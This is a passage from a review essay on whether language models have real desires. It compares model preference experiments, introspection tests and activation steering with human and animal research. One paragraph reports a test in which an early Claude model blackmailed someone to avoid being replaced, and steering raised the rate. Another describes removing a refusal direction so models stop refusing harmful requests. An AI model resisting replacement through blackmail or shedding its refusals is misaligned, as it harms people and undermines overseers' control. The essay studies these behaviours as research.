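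People have generally passed transitivity tests, in moral judgement as well as in other choices, so the models look worse, but the comparison favours people in two ways. First, researchers have to estimate a person's probabilities from repeated choices, so they forgive small violations that could be due to chance, whereas Wasson and colleagues read each probability directly from the model before it could reason. Second, human studies often average over different questions. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four put physical harm first and disloyalty last, as most people did. For at least three of them, the average ranking matched none of the separate rankings, so averaging may also make people look more orderly than they are.

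Wasson and colleagues point out that order also affects people's moral choices. People and models therefore share this weakness, though it seems worse in models that answer without reasoning. To measure how much worse, someone would have to show people the same pairs in both orders and compare their separate rankings.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model's inconsistencies come from several rankings, each consistent on its own. They had seven models compare jokes, potential victims of a runaway car, the populations of cities and the half-lives of isotopes. GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

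Chawla and colleagues mainly tested whether a model that usually picks A over B and B over C also picks A over C, at least as often as it picks the winner in the more one-sided of the first two contests. Every model failed, even with the wording and the order fixed. They take this to rule out a single ranking with noise, but their test assumes that every option is equally noisy. The formula that Mazeika and colleagues used lets the noise differ between options, so it is compatible with some of the failures, but not with the circular preference among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. People often fail the same test, according to a 2006 review by Jörg Rieskamp and colleagues.

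Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixture to human answers about the runaway car. The effective number of rankings was 2.57 for people and between 1.00 and 4.89 for the models. But the human answers came from a group, which can produce several rankings even if each person has only one. The number for models is also a doubtful measure of competing values. One model's answers about city populations gave an effective number of 4.86, although there is only one correct order, so some of its "rankings" may just be different ways of guessing.

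### Judging what someone else would pay

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked them about flights, apartments and hotels. The questions included how much the person would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change before the person had no preference between it and another.

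Suppose a model estimates that a traveler would pay up to $500 for a flight listed at $400, and up to $450 for one listed at $380. The flights would leave him $100 and $70 better off, so the second would have to be $30 cheaper to be as attractive as the first. If the model instead estimates that the second could cost $20 more and be equally attractive, no single set of values fits its estimates.

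The two methods disagreed by more than chance would explain in 42–88% of comparisons, depending on the model. In 2–13% they clearly favoured opposite offers. Even the best-fitting utility function was typically off by 2–6% of the price for flights and apartments and by 19–45% for hotels.

These numbers concern the model's estimates of a person's preferences, not its own preferences. An estate agent who contradicts himself about what a client would pay may be bad at his job, but we learn little from this about what he wants for himself. The study does show that a model can be unreliable at judging what a customer wants.

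The nearest human results are Lichtenstein and Slovic's preference reversals. Those reversals were far more common, but people were choosing between bets that were almost equally good, and they were reporting their own preferences. Ford and colleagues had no human participants, and they say the useful question is whether models contradict themselves more than the people they stand in for.

Context can also push people and models in the same direction. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), every model chose the premium version of a product more often when the prompt suggested pleasure than when it suggested practical use, and the average model was more than twice as likely to choose it. Paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised the rate by only 36%. Similar changes affect people substantially, so models may be less sensitive to payment method than people are.

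### Scattered failures and consistent ones

A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models fail this way. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models the same tasks at least 30 times each, including science questions and programming problems. They then split the errors into two parts:

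error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance measures how much its results scatter around that average. They define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model makes exactly the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes show no consistent direction.

As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, a larger share of their errors came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions the trend was flat or reversed. Hägele and colleagues infer that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to steadily pursue a wrong goal.

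The measure used by Hägele and colleagues can rate a model as more incoherent because it succeeds more often. If a model passes a single pass-or-fail test with probability *p*, its error is 1 − *p* and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so its error-incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is *p*. A model that passes 90% of the time therefore scores 0.9 and one that passes 10% of the time scores 0.1, although most people would call the first more dependable. This does not explain away the finding about length, because when Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same programming tasks, the longer attempts were still more scattered, even though the success rates were similar.

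The tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe training had rewarded the right thing. They warn that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could dominate as models improve. The boat that circled to collect points failed in this way.

The study's only evidence about humans is a survey. One group of people ranked AI models, humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second. The survey measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether people's errors become more scattered over a long job.

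An agent can make scattered errors and still reach its goal, as the walker does despite missteps. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers reduced the variance, as theory predicts. An agent that can check its work and try again may get a similar benefit, but not when an error is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

### Working for a preferred outcome

People who want something usually make some effort to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such effort in seven models. They first had each model choose between outcomes, such as saving people of various nationalities or adopting various policies. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94% of further choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's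 entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

Three other models judged pairs of texts without knowing what was at stake. The researchers used the same method to compare other changes to the prompt, and 50% would mean no difference:

| Prompt | Compared with | Share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
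| Plea to do well | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The high-ranked outcomes made no detectable difference to the quality of the models' work. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a competition with nothing at stake, and this was still true when the models could reason before writing essays. The effect of the plea shows that the models could do better and that the judges could detect the improvement. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the preferences in forced choices are not desires that motivate a model in the way similar preferences might motivate an animal.

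This is the clearest apparent asymmetry between people and models in these experiments, but part of it may come from the outcomes the researchers offered. In many pairs both outcomes were good, and a person who would rather save one group of strangers than another might work equally hard for either. People can also be insensitive to how much good their work does. In 2018, Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope paid thousands of people a flat fee to press keys for ten minutes. Participants scored about a quarter higher if their points also earned a little money for charity, but raising the donation tenfold made almost no difference.

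However, those participants worked harder for a charity than for nothing, and the models did not. Pressing keys is tiring, so people have a reason to put in less effort, which a good cause can outweigh. A model doesn't get tired, and developers train it to do good work whoever benefits. It may also treat a generous sponsor in a prompt as fictional. Any of these could hide a preference that would affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

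The harmful outcomes did affect the models' writing, even after the researchers removed outright refusals. The consequences mentioned in a prompt can therefore change how well a model works, but perhaps mainly when it was trained to avoid them. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted which charities they recommended and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. Preferences may therefore affect what a model agrees to do more than how hard it tries.

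Stated preferences can also poorly predict choices that directly determine the result. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fitted preferences to models' answers and used them to predict choices in the last round of several games, where no later moves mattered. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the model would win for itself.

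GPT-4o's ranking of lives by nationality is therefore weak evidence that an agent built on it would act to save one nationality before another. But Zhou and Ackerman's result doesn't show that agents lack aims. A coding agent may try one fix after another to make a test pass, whether or not it would rank a passing test above other outcomes when asked to choose. A fairer comparison would give agents and human freelancers the same long job and show both that extra work was bringing about an outcome they had ranked high or low. If the freelancers worked harder for outcomes they had ranked high and the agents didn't, critics could cite a measured difference between them.

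## What people and models say about their own motives

People can usually say what they want without first watching what they choose. A woman who wants bread can say so before she leaves the house. Someone skeptical of AI risk may think this first-person knowledge shows that human desires are genuine, whereas a language model only produces text about wanting. Experiments have tested how well people know their own motives and whether a model's reports ever depend on what is happening inside it.

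### Explaining a choice

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and behaviour. In one experiment, 52 shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked whether position could have mattered, almost everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some may have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

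People sometimes report correctly what influenced them, but Nisbett and Wilson thought even these reports were guesses about what would influence anybody. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job application and rate the applicant's intelligence, among other things. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether the applicant had good academic credentials or had spilled coffee at the interview. The women then said how much each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the application guessed how such details would affect their own ratings.

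For judgments of the applicant's intelligence, the women's reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses had one of 0.98. For how much the women liked the applicant, their reports had a correlation of −0.31, and the observers did no better. Each figure compares only five average effects, so the exact numbers mean little. But the experiment supports the rule that an accurate report shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

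Split-brain patients provide a more dramatic example. Surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of these patients' brains to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a chicken's claw that only the left half of his brain could see and a snowy scene that only the right half could see. He then pointed to related pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The left half, which controlled his speech, had not seen the snow, but he immediately explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

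The patient's explanation for choosing a shovel was false, but the choice made sense because one half of his brain had seen snow. So a person can invent a reason for an action that had a real one. Split-brain patients are few and their brains are unusual, so their explanations show that people can invent reasons when they lack information, but not how often healthy people do it.

### Defending the wrong choice

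Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found that healthy people can give reasons for choices they did not make. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times per session, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the participant the rejected photograph and asked why they had chosen it.

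Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. The total was no more than 26% even when Johansson and colleagues included people who said afterwards that they had noticed something. People explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their real ones. Some praised a feature that only the rejected face had, so they can't have been describing their original reason. Others mentioned a feature of the face they had really chosen, which suggests some trace of the original choice remained.

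Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too embarrassed to say so. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), Hall and colleagues repeated the trick with jam and tea at a market, and people detected no more than a third of the swaps. They missed at least half even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

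These are choices that people have little reason to care about. Someone who asks for beer and gets milk will notice, and Johansson and colleagues don't doubt that people can form detailed intentions. *People confabulate with high confidence* reports that other researchers have since found choice blindness in economic, political and moral decisions. It links confident but false explanations to decisions with weak internal support. So the effect extends beyond trivial choices, but it may be much weaker for things a person has long wanted.

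### What people get right

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, found much better self-knowledge. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes that differed in nine features, such as size and traffic, and then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the true weights from the choices. The average correlation between the reported and estimated weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another. In a third study, where people chose between films, it was 0.57. When the researchers asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, the average guess was 0.44.

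Observers who saw all of a participant's choices, and earned more for accurate answers, did worse than the participant, so people's accuracy came from more than common sense or watching themselves choose. Participants were less accurate in describing how they had combined the features, and only 35–47% got this completely right, compared with about 17% by chance. They also knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they chose, and people seldom do this when shopping.

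These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. A person may know that she cares about size and still not know that she favours whatever is on the right. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that introspection can be expected to reveal only the process. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than observers do about their own emotions, evaluations and plans. Their evidence therefore gives more reason to doubt people's explanations of why they want something than their knowledge of what they want.

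### Preferences that training put there

A model could have learned to talk about motives from human writing, so a good test gives it a motive without describing that motive to it. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices without labelling them as such. The models could then report which tendency they had.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, extended the method to more detailed preferences. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. They randomly drew each character's weights for five features, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They trained two OpenAI models on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights. In new conversations, they asked the models to imagine being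 a character making a decision and to report only the weights.

The table compares the results with those of Morris and colleagues.

| Who reported the weights | Correlation with actual weights | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| People choosing homes | 0.80 | Observers: 0.63 |
| People choosing films | 0.57 | Observers: 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 0.54 | Same model before training: 0.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.50 | Same model before training: −0.01 |

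The models clearly reported something that training had taught them. But the comparison with people is rough because the models passed an easier test. The untrained models had not seen the choices, while the human observers had. Felix Binder and colleagues came closer to the human test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained models to predict their own behaviour, and each model predicted its own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data did.

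Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that their models introspected. Training a model to choose like Macbeth may also have changed what it says about Macbeth's tastes, without any introspection. The preferences also belonged to characters, so the results fit the role-play account of language models just as well as they fit any account on which the model itself wants low ceilings.

The models reported more accurately after Plunkett and colleagues trained them on correct reports for half of the characters. The correlation for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The models also became better at reporting preferences they had without special training. Accurate self-description is therefore partly a skill developers can teach, and they could presumably also teach a model to describe itself wrongly.

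### Inserting a thought

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) used activation steering to test whether a model could notice changes to its internal activity. To find the pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded the model's activity when someone asked about dust and subtracted its average activity when someone asked about other words. He told the model that he might insert a thought, added the pattern to its activity, and asked whether it detected anything.

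Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 reported detecting an inserted thought and named it correctly in about 20% of trials when the thought was inserted at the best strength and location. It had to report the thought before using the word, so it could not work out the answer from its own text. In 100 trials with nothing inserted, it never reported detecting anything.

To check whether the inserted patterns just made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey added them while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no. The model did not say yes more often. To check whether it claimed to detect a thought only as a way to mention dust, he invited it to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The success rate was still 18%. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a similar test, in which the model is told that half of the trials are controls.

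The model still usually failed to detect the inserted concept. With "ocean" inserted, it once denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Even when it succeeded, it may have invented its remarks about how the thought felt. The inserted concepts were also mostly words, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can detect a desire.

Another of Lindsey's tests resembles choice blindness. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer as though the model had written it. When he asked about the word afterwards, the model said it had been an accident. But when he also inserted the concept of bread into the model's activity from before the answer, it accepted the word as intended. This suggests that the model was checking its earlier activity and not just rereading the text. It noticed the kind of switch that many people might have missed in Johansson's experiment,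 though "bread" was much more obviously out of place than another attractive face.

### Reasons written before an answer

Many models now reason in writing before they answer, but this reasoning doesn't always reveal their motives. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, the written reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

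The shoppers similarly left out the position of the stockings. But Chen and colleagues measured what models mention without being asked, while Nisbett and Wilson also asked people directly. As Plunkett and colleagues point out, a model may be able to report an influence that it doesn't bring up by itself.

### Genuine and less genuine wants

In *The "humans are imperfect reporters too" defense* (May 2026), Hullman objects to replies like the one the speaker in her seminar sketch gives, that people also report their own beliefs and desires badly. She calls this bad logic. We have no solid reason to think that human and machine reports come from similar processes, and the unreliability of both does not give us one.

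She is right that two things can make the same error and still work differently, as a sundial and a wristwatch do when both are ten minutes slow. The experiments on people rebut only the argument that a model can't want anything because it sometimes makes up its reasons. They give no reason to think that it does want something. Accurate reports, such as those about Macbeth's flats, are better evidence for that, but even these could come from a process very different from the one in people.

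Hullman also thinks people came to believe in desires because they can tell which of their own wants are more genuine. Someone may take a job because it fits a pattern, for example, and sense that it isn't what she really wants. On this view, judging people and machines only by what they say or do leaves out the experience that gave words like "desire" their meaning.

That sense of what is genuine can mislead. The participants in Johansson's experiment were as confident about choices they had not made as about real ones. Morris and colleagues also found that people who described themselves as insightful were no better at reporting how they chose. But neither team asked people which of their long-term aims were really their own. In 1999 Kennon Sheldon and Andrew Elliot found that students worked harder and longer at goals they pursued out of interest or conviction than at those they pursued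 out of pressure or guilt. The distinction Hullman describes therefore seems to reflect a real difference in how people act.

Nobody has shown that models can draw a similar distinction among their own aims. Researchers could ask an agent which of its tasks it would continue without instructions, then see whether the answer predicts what the agent does. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's study didn't work harder for outcomes they had ranked high, which is a reason to doubt that such answers would currently predict much.

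### Evidence of desire and the meaning of "desire"

A critic could go further than Hullman and say, much like Searle, that the word "goal" means a felt desire. Even a 100% success rate in Lindsey's experiments wouldn't refute this view, because the experiments don't address whether models have experiences.

But people also use the word "want" for states they don't feel at the time. A medical student still wants to become a doctor while she is asleep. A man may deny wanting his former wife back, and his friends may rightly disbelieve him because he phones her every night. Children learn the word partly from adults who can't feel what the children feel, as when a father sees his daughter reach for a cup and says she wants juice. The critic can answer that all these people are at least capable of feeling desire. This position is coherent, but it rests on a view about consciousness that the accuracy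 of people's reports doesn't support.

The same test can be used to judge whether people's and models' reports of their own motives are evidence of desire. A report is stronger evidence if it would have been different had the motive been different, and if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. People have passed this test for some of their preferences, and models have passed parts of it in narrower settings.

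A model's denial may be much weaker evidence than its admission. Suppose researchers insert a thought into a model in half of a set of trials, and the model reports 20% of the inserted thoughts and never gives a false alarm. When it reports nothing, there is still a 44% chance that a thought was there. If hidden aims were as hard for a model to detect, its sincere statement that it had none should do little to reassure its developers.

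## Changing motives from inside brains and networks

Researchers can study motives without relying on self-reports, by changing something inside a brain or a network and watching what the animal or program then pursues. If changing one internal state reliably changes the pursuit, that state helps to cause it. Neuroscientists do this mostly with mice and rats, because they can rarely interfere so precisely with a human brain.

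### Switching on hunger

In *AGRP neurons are sufficient to orchestrate feeding behavior rapidly and without training* (2011), Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson studied a group of cells in the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. They gave these cells a light-sensitive protein so that light would make them fire. When the light came on, well-fed mice began eating voraciously within minutes, and they ate nearly as much as mice that had gone 24 hours without food. Control mice showed no change. Activating only 800 neurons was enough, and the effect grew with the number of neurons activated and the frequency and duration of the stimulation. The mice needed no training, and they ate rather than drank.

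Later experiments suggest that the neurons produce motivation as well as chewing, which could be a reflex. Silencing the AGRP neurons made hungry mice eat less. When the neurons were activated in fed mice, the mice worked about as hard for a food pellet as mice that had fasted. Zhou and Ackerman looked for this kind of effort in language models and did not find it.

Researchers still disagree about how the neurons motivate a mouse to eat. One group found signs that their activity is unpleasant, so a mouse might eat to make it stop. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* argues that the neurons make eating more rewarding. So scientists can know that a state causes an animal to pursue something without knowing whether it works mainly by being unpleasant or by making the pursuit more rewarding.

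### A repulsive cue becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, changed what rats wanted by changing the state of their bodies. Whenever one lever slid into the cage, a tube squirted a solution about three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. The rats learned to turn away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

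After at least 50 of these pairings, the researchers gave the rats injections that mimic a severe shortage of sodium. The next day, the salt lever appeared without salt. The rats approached it the first time they saw it, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They showed no extra interest in the other two levers, so they were not just more excitable. Once their sodium levels recovered, the salt lever lost most of its attraction.

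A rat that relied only on a stored value for the lever would have kept avoiding it until it tasted the salt again and found it pleasant. If the stored value were −2, multiplying it by any positive number to represent a stronger appetite would leave it negative. The body's need must therefore be able to reverse the sign, for instance by adding 4 to make +2. Robinson and Berridge conclude that each time an animal encounters a cue, its brain works out how attractive the cue is from what the animal has learned and its current state.

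The rats nibbled the lever even though the salt had always come whatever they did. The experiment therefore shows an attraction to a cue more clearly than it shows a desire that works together with beliefs. An older experiment is better evidence of such a desire. In 1968 E. E. Krieckhaus and George Wolf taught rats to get salty water by pressing a lever, before the rats had any need of salt. When the rats were later short of sodium, they pressed persistently, although the lever no longer delivered anything.

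### Wanting without liking

In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* (2016), Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish the pleasure of a reward, which they call "liking", from the pull that a reward or its cue exerts, which they call "wanting". The two usually go together, but they argue that "wanting" depends on large brain systems that use the chemical dopamine, while "liking" depends on smaller systems that do not need it. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) counts learning as a third separable part of reward.

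Researchers measure liking in rats by watching their faces. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws after tasting sugar, and gape after tasting something disgusting. In 1989, Berridge and colleagues reported that rats whose dopamine had been almost entirely destroyed would not eat, but reacted to sugar in their mouths much as normal rats do.

The salt experiment does not clearly separate the two, because over 80% of the rats showed signs of liking when they saw the lever and so may have been expecting pleasure. Dopamine's role in wanting salt is also uncertain. Robinson and Berridge found a large rise in activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine, when salt-deprived rats saw the lever. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in that region had no effect on rodents' appetite for salt.

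Some of the human evidence comes from a drug side effect. Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce dopamine, and doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists, drugs that act on dopamine receptors. *Pathological gambling caused by drugs used to treat Parkinson disease* (Dodd, Klos and colleagues, 2005) described 11 patients who had become compulsive gamblers, nine of them on pramipexole. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that the change could take as little as a month.

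Larger studies found the same link. According to the medical news site MDedge, a study of 3,090 patients found problem gambling in 3.5% of those on dopamine agonists and 1.6% of the rest. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (Corvol et al., 2018) followed patients over time and counted compulsive shopping, eating and sexual behaviour as well as gambling. The Pharmaceutical Journal reports that after five years, 51.5% of patients who had taken dopamine agonists had experienced at least one of these problems, compared with 12.4% of those who had never taken them. The risk rose with the dose and the length of treatment. Levodopa, another Parkinson's drug, which raises dopamine, was not strongly linked to these problems.

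Nobody assigned these patients to drugs at random, and *Non-Motor Symptoms* notes that such compulsions also occur in untreated patients. Corvol and colleagues found that the compulsions gradually went away after patients stopped the drugs, but *Efficacy and safety of clonidine for the treatment of impulse control disorder* cites a study in which only 40% of patients were in remission 3.5 years after stopping or cutting down. Still, the dose effect and the contrast with levodopa make it likely that the drugs help cause the compulsions.

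The same drugs led one patient to gamble and another to shop, so they seem to strengthen an existing tendency instead of supplying a particular aim. A man who gambles away his savings while taking pramipexole still wants to gamble, even though the drug helped cause the desire. So if engineers can cause a network to pursue something, that is not by itself a reason to call the pursuit fake. And if animals can want something without enjoying it, showing that a network enjoys nothing is not enough to show that it has no drives.

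### How activation steering works

A language model turns each word it processes into a long list of numbers, called activations, and revises the list in a series of layers. Activation steering, which Lindsey used to insert thoughts into a model, changes these numbers while the model runs but leaves its parameters unchanged. One common method has four steps.

1. Collect two sets of texts that differ mainly in one respect, such as flattering and plain answers to the same questions.
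2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at a chosen layer.
3. Average each set and subtract one average from the other. The difference is the steering vector, *v*.
4. Run the model on new questions, replacing the activations *a* at that layer with *a* + α*v*. The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the model the other way.

Suppose a layer had only three numbers, averaging (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) for flattering answers and (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) for plain ones. The vector would be the difference, (0.8, 0, 0.4). With α = 2, the engineer would add 1.6 to the first number and 0.8 to the third at each word.

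If adding a steering vector makes a model flatter people more, the vector may represent flattery, but it may also represent cheerfulness or long answers. Careful researchers therefore try other vectors of the same length, reverse the vector's sign, and check that the model can still do unrelated tasks. In 2024 Daniel Tan and colleagues found that a steering vector's effect can vary widely from one input to another, and that for some traits it often has the opposite of the intended effect.

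### Moving a target in a maze

In 2023 Ulisse Mini, Alexander Turner and colleagues studied a small network that steered a cartoon mouse through mazes containing cheese. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so the network seemed to have two competing goals.

One layer of the network had 128 grids of activations, each a rough map of the maze. In 11 of them, activity was high where the cheese was. By raising a single number in one of these grids, the researchers could often send the mouse to a square of their choice, as if the cheese were there. This worked less well for squares far from the usual route to the corner.

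Arghal and colleagues had not shown that their maze-solving language model used its internal map. In this experiment, editing the network's map changed the mouse's route. The mouse also had to turn left in one maze and right in another to reach the new target, so the edit changed its destination, not just a habit of turning. But the edit may have changed where the network "believed" the cheese was without changing its preference for cheese, much as a false sign can send someone to the wrong shop without giving them a new desire.

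### Traits and preferences in language models

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues used steering to change the character of two open language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They looked for vectors for malice, flattery and inventing facts. For each trait, another model wrote instructions to show or avoid it and questions to bring it out. The researchers then compared the activations when the models answered under the two kinds of instruction. Adding a vector strengthened its trait, as judged by a separate model.

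They also trained the models further on various sets of texts, some of which contained errors or bad behaviour. The further this training moved a model's activations along a trait's vector, the more of that trait the model showed afterwards, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.97. Nobody was adding the vector at that point, which suggests that the vectors track something that also changes when models change character in ordinary training.

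Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic studied preferences more directly in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They built vectors for emotions from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about characters who felt them. Then they had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities, from appealing to repugnant. They added a vector while the model read some of the activities, using the rest for comparison. Adding "blissful" raised an activity's score by roughly 200 points on the scale used for chess ratings, and adding "hostile" lowered it by roughly 300. If two activities had been equally popular, the model would then choose the one paired with "blissful" about 76% of the time, or the one paired with "hostile" about 15% of the time.

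In a test where an early version of the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, it did so in 22% of trials. Adding a vector for desperation raised the rate to about 70%, while adding one for calm nearly eliminated the blackmail. The researchers don't claim that the model feels desperate. The vectors are more like dopamine agonists than like a particular desire, since each can affect many choices, and what the model does depends on its options in the situation. A company ran the study on its own model, and outsiders cannot repeat it without access to the model's activations.

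### Are these the missing states?

Steering vectors are good candidates for the hidden code that Ramsey, Stich and Garon said would undermine their 1990 argument, if the vectors are separate, meaningful and able to cause behaviour.

The vectors' causal role is the best established of these three properties. The evidence that they mean what their labels say is weaker, because researchers choose the label when they choose the examples, and a vector labeled "malice" might instead represent playing a villain.

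Whether the vectors are separate depends partly on the angle between their directions. Two directions can involve all the same units and still be nearly independent if they are close to perpendicular. The overlap between two random directions, measured from 0 to 1, is typically about 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of units. With the four hidden units in Ramsey and colleagues' network, that is 0.5, so a change along one direction would usually disturb another. With 10,000 units, it is 0.01. Large networks therefore have room for many separate codes, even though each unit takes part in many of them. Real directions are not random, however, and those for related traits can overlap a good deal.

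In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a chat model's tendency to refuse requests can be changed unusually cleanly, leaving most of its other behavior the same. In each of 13 open models, removing one direction from the internal activations nearly stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and did little damage to its other abilities. Adding that direction made the model refuse harmless requests too.

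This still doesn't establish the kind of claim people make in folk psychology when they say that Alice went to the office to see her assistant and not to send e-mail. Adding a vector shows that a state can produce an action, but not that it produced a particular one. Removing a vector can also mislead, because a second motive may then produce the same action. Researchers would have to record which states were active at the time and trace their effects through the later layers. This is possible in principle for a network, but not yet for a person like Alice.

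The 1990 argument also still has some force against lasting beliefs and desires, because steering changes temporary activations, not the shared parameters that produce them. Brains may also store many motives in shared connections. Hunger seems to have dedicated circuitry that includes AGRP neurons, but nobody has found a group of cells for the desire to see the Alps.

### From concepts to goals

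Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, explains that to identify a goal with these methods, researchers need to find both a proposition and the system's attitude to it. He calls this propositional interpretability. They need the whole proposition because a network in which the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". They need the attitude because a system that believes there has been an earthquake is very different from one that has an earthquake as its goal.

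Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought logger", which would list a system's attitudes as they change. A chess program's log might record that its goal is to win, that it puts its chance of winning at 80% if it moves its queen to f8, and that its goal is now to make that move. He expects building one to take decades. He does not require the network to store such sentences, and thinks even systems of the kind Ramsey and colleagues described can have beliefs and desires.

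Methods so far work better for beliefs than for motives. Goldstein and Levinstein report that researchers could tell from the Othello-playing network's activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. According to Chalmers, when researchers changed the activity to represent a white piece where there was a black one, the network chose moves that suited the altered board. In another experiment, researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

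Anthropic used a different method on Claude 3 Sonnet. It trained a second network to break the model's activity down into up to 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at once. Just under half seemed to have an understandable meaning, though Claude itself did the interpreting. Strengthening a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model talk about the bridge obsessively, but this does not show that the model wanted anything to happen to the bridge, or even wanted to talk about it. Chalmers makes a similar point about a feature for flattery, which could be a goal of flattering people or just a trait. He says it is not obvious that current methods can find goals at all.

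Engineers could tell these apart by combining steering with changes in what the model believes. Suppose they found a vector that seemed to stand for wanting a file to survive. They could add it and tell the model in some trials that the backup software protects the file, and in others that it destroys the file. If the vector stands for a desire, the model should run the software in the first case and block it in the second. If the vector only makes the model talk about files or run backups, it won't have both effects. Krieckhaus and Wolf's rats passed a simpler version of this test, because need led them to use what they had learned about the lever.

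### Behaviour and the meaning of a state

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers cannot work out what an internal state is by studying it in isolation. They criticise the common procedure of listing the features of a belief or desire, looking for a state inside the network that has them, and concluding that the network believes or desires something.

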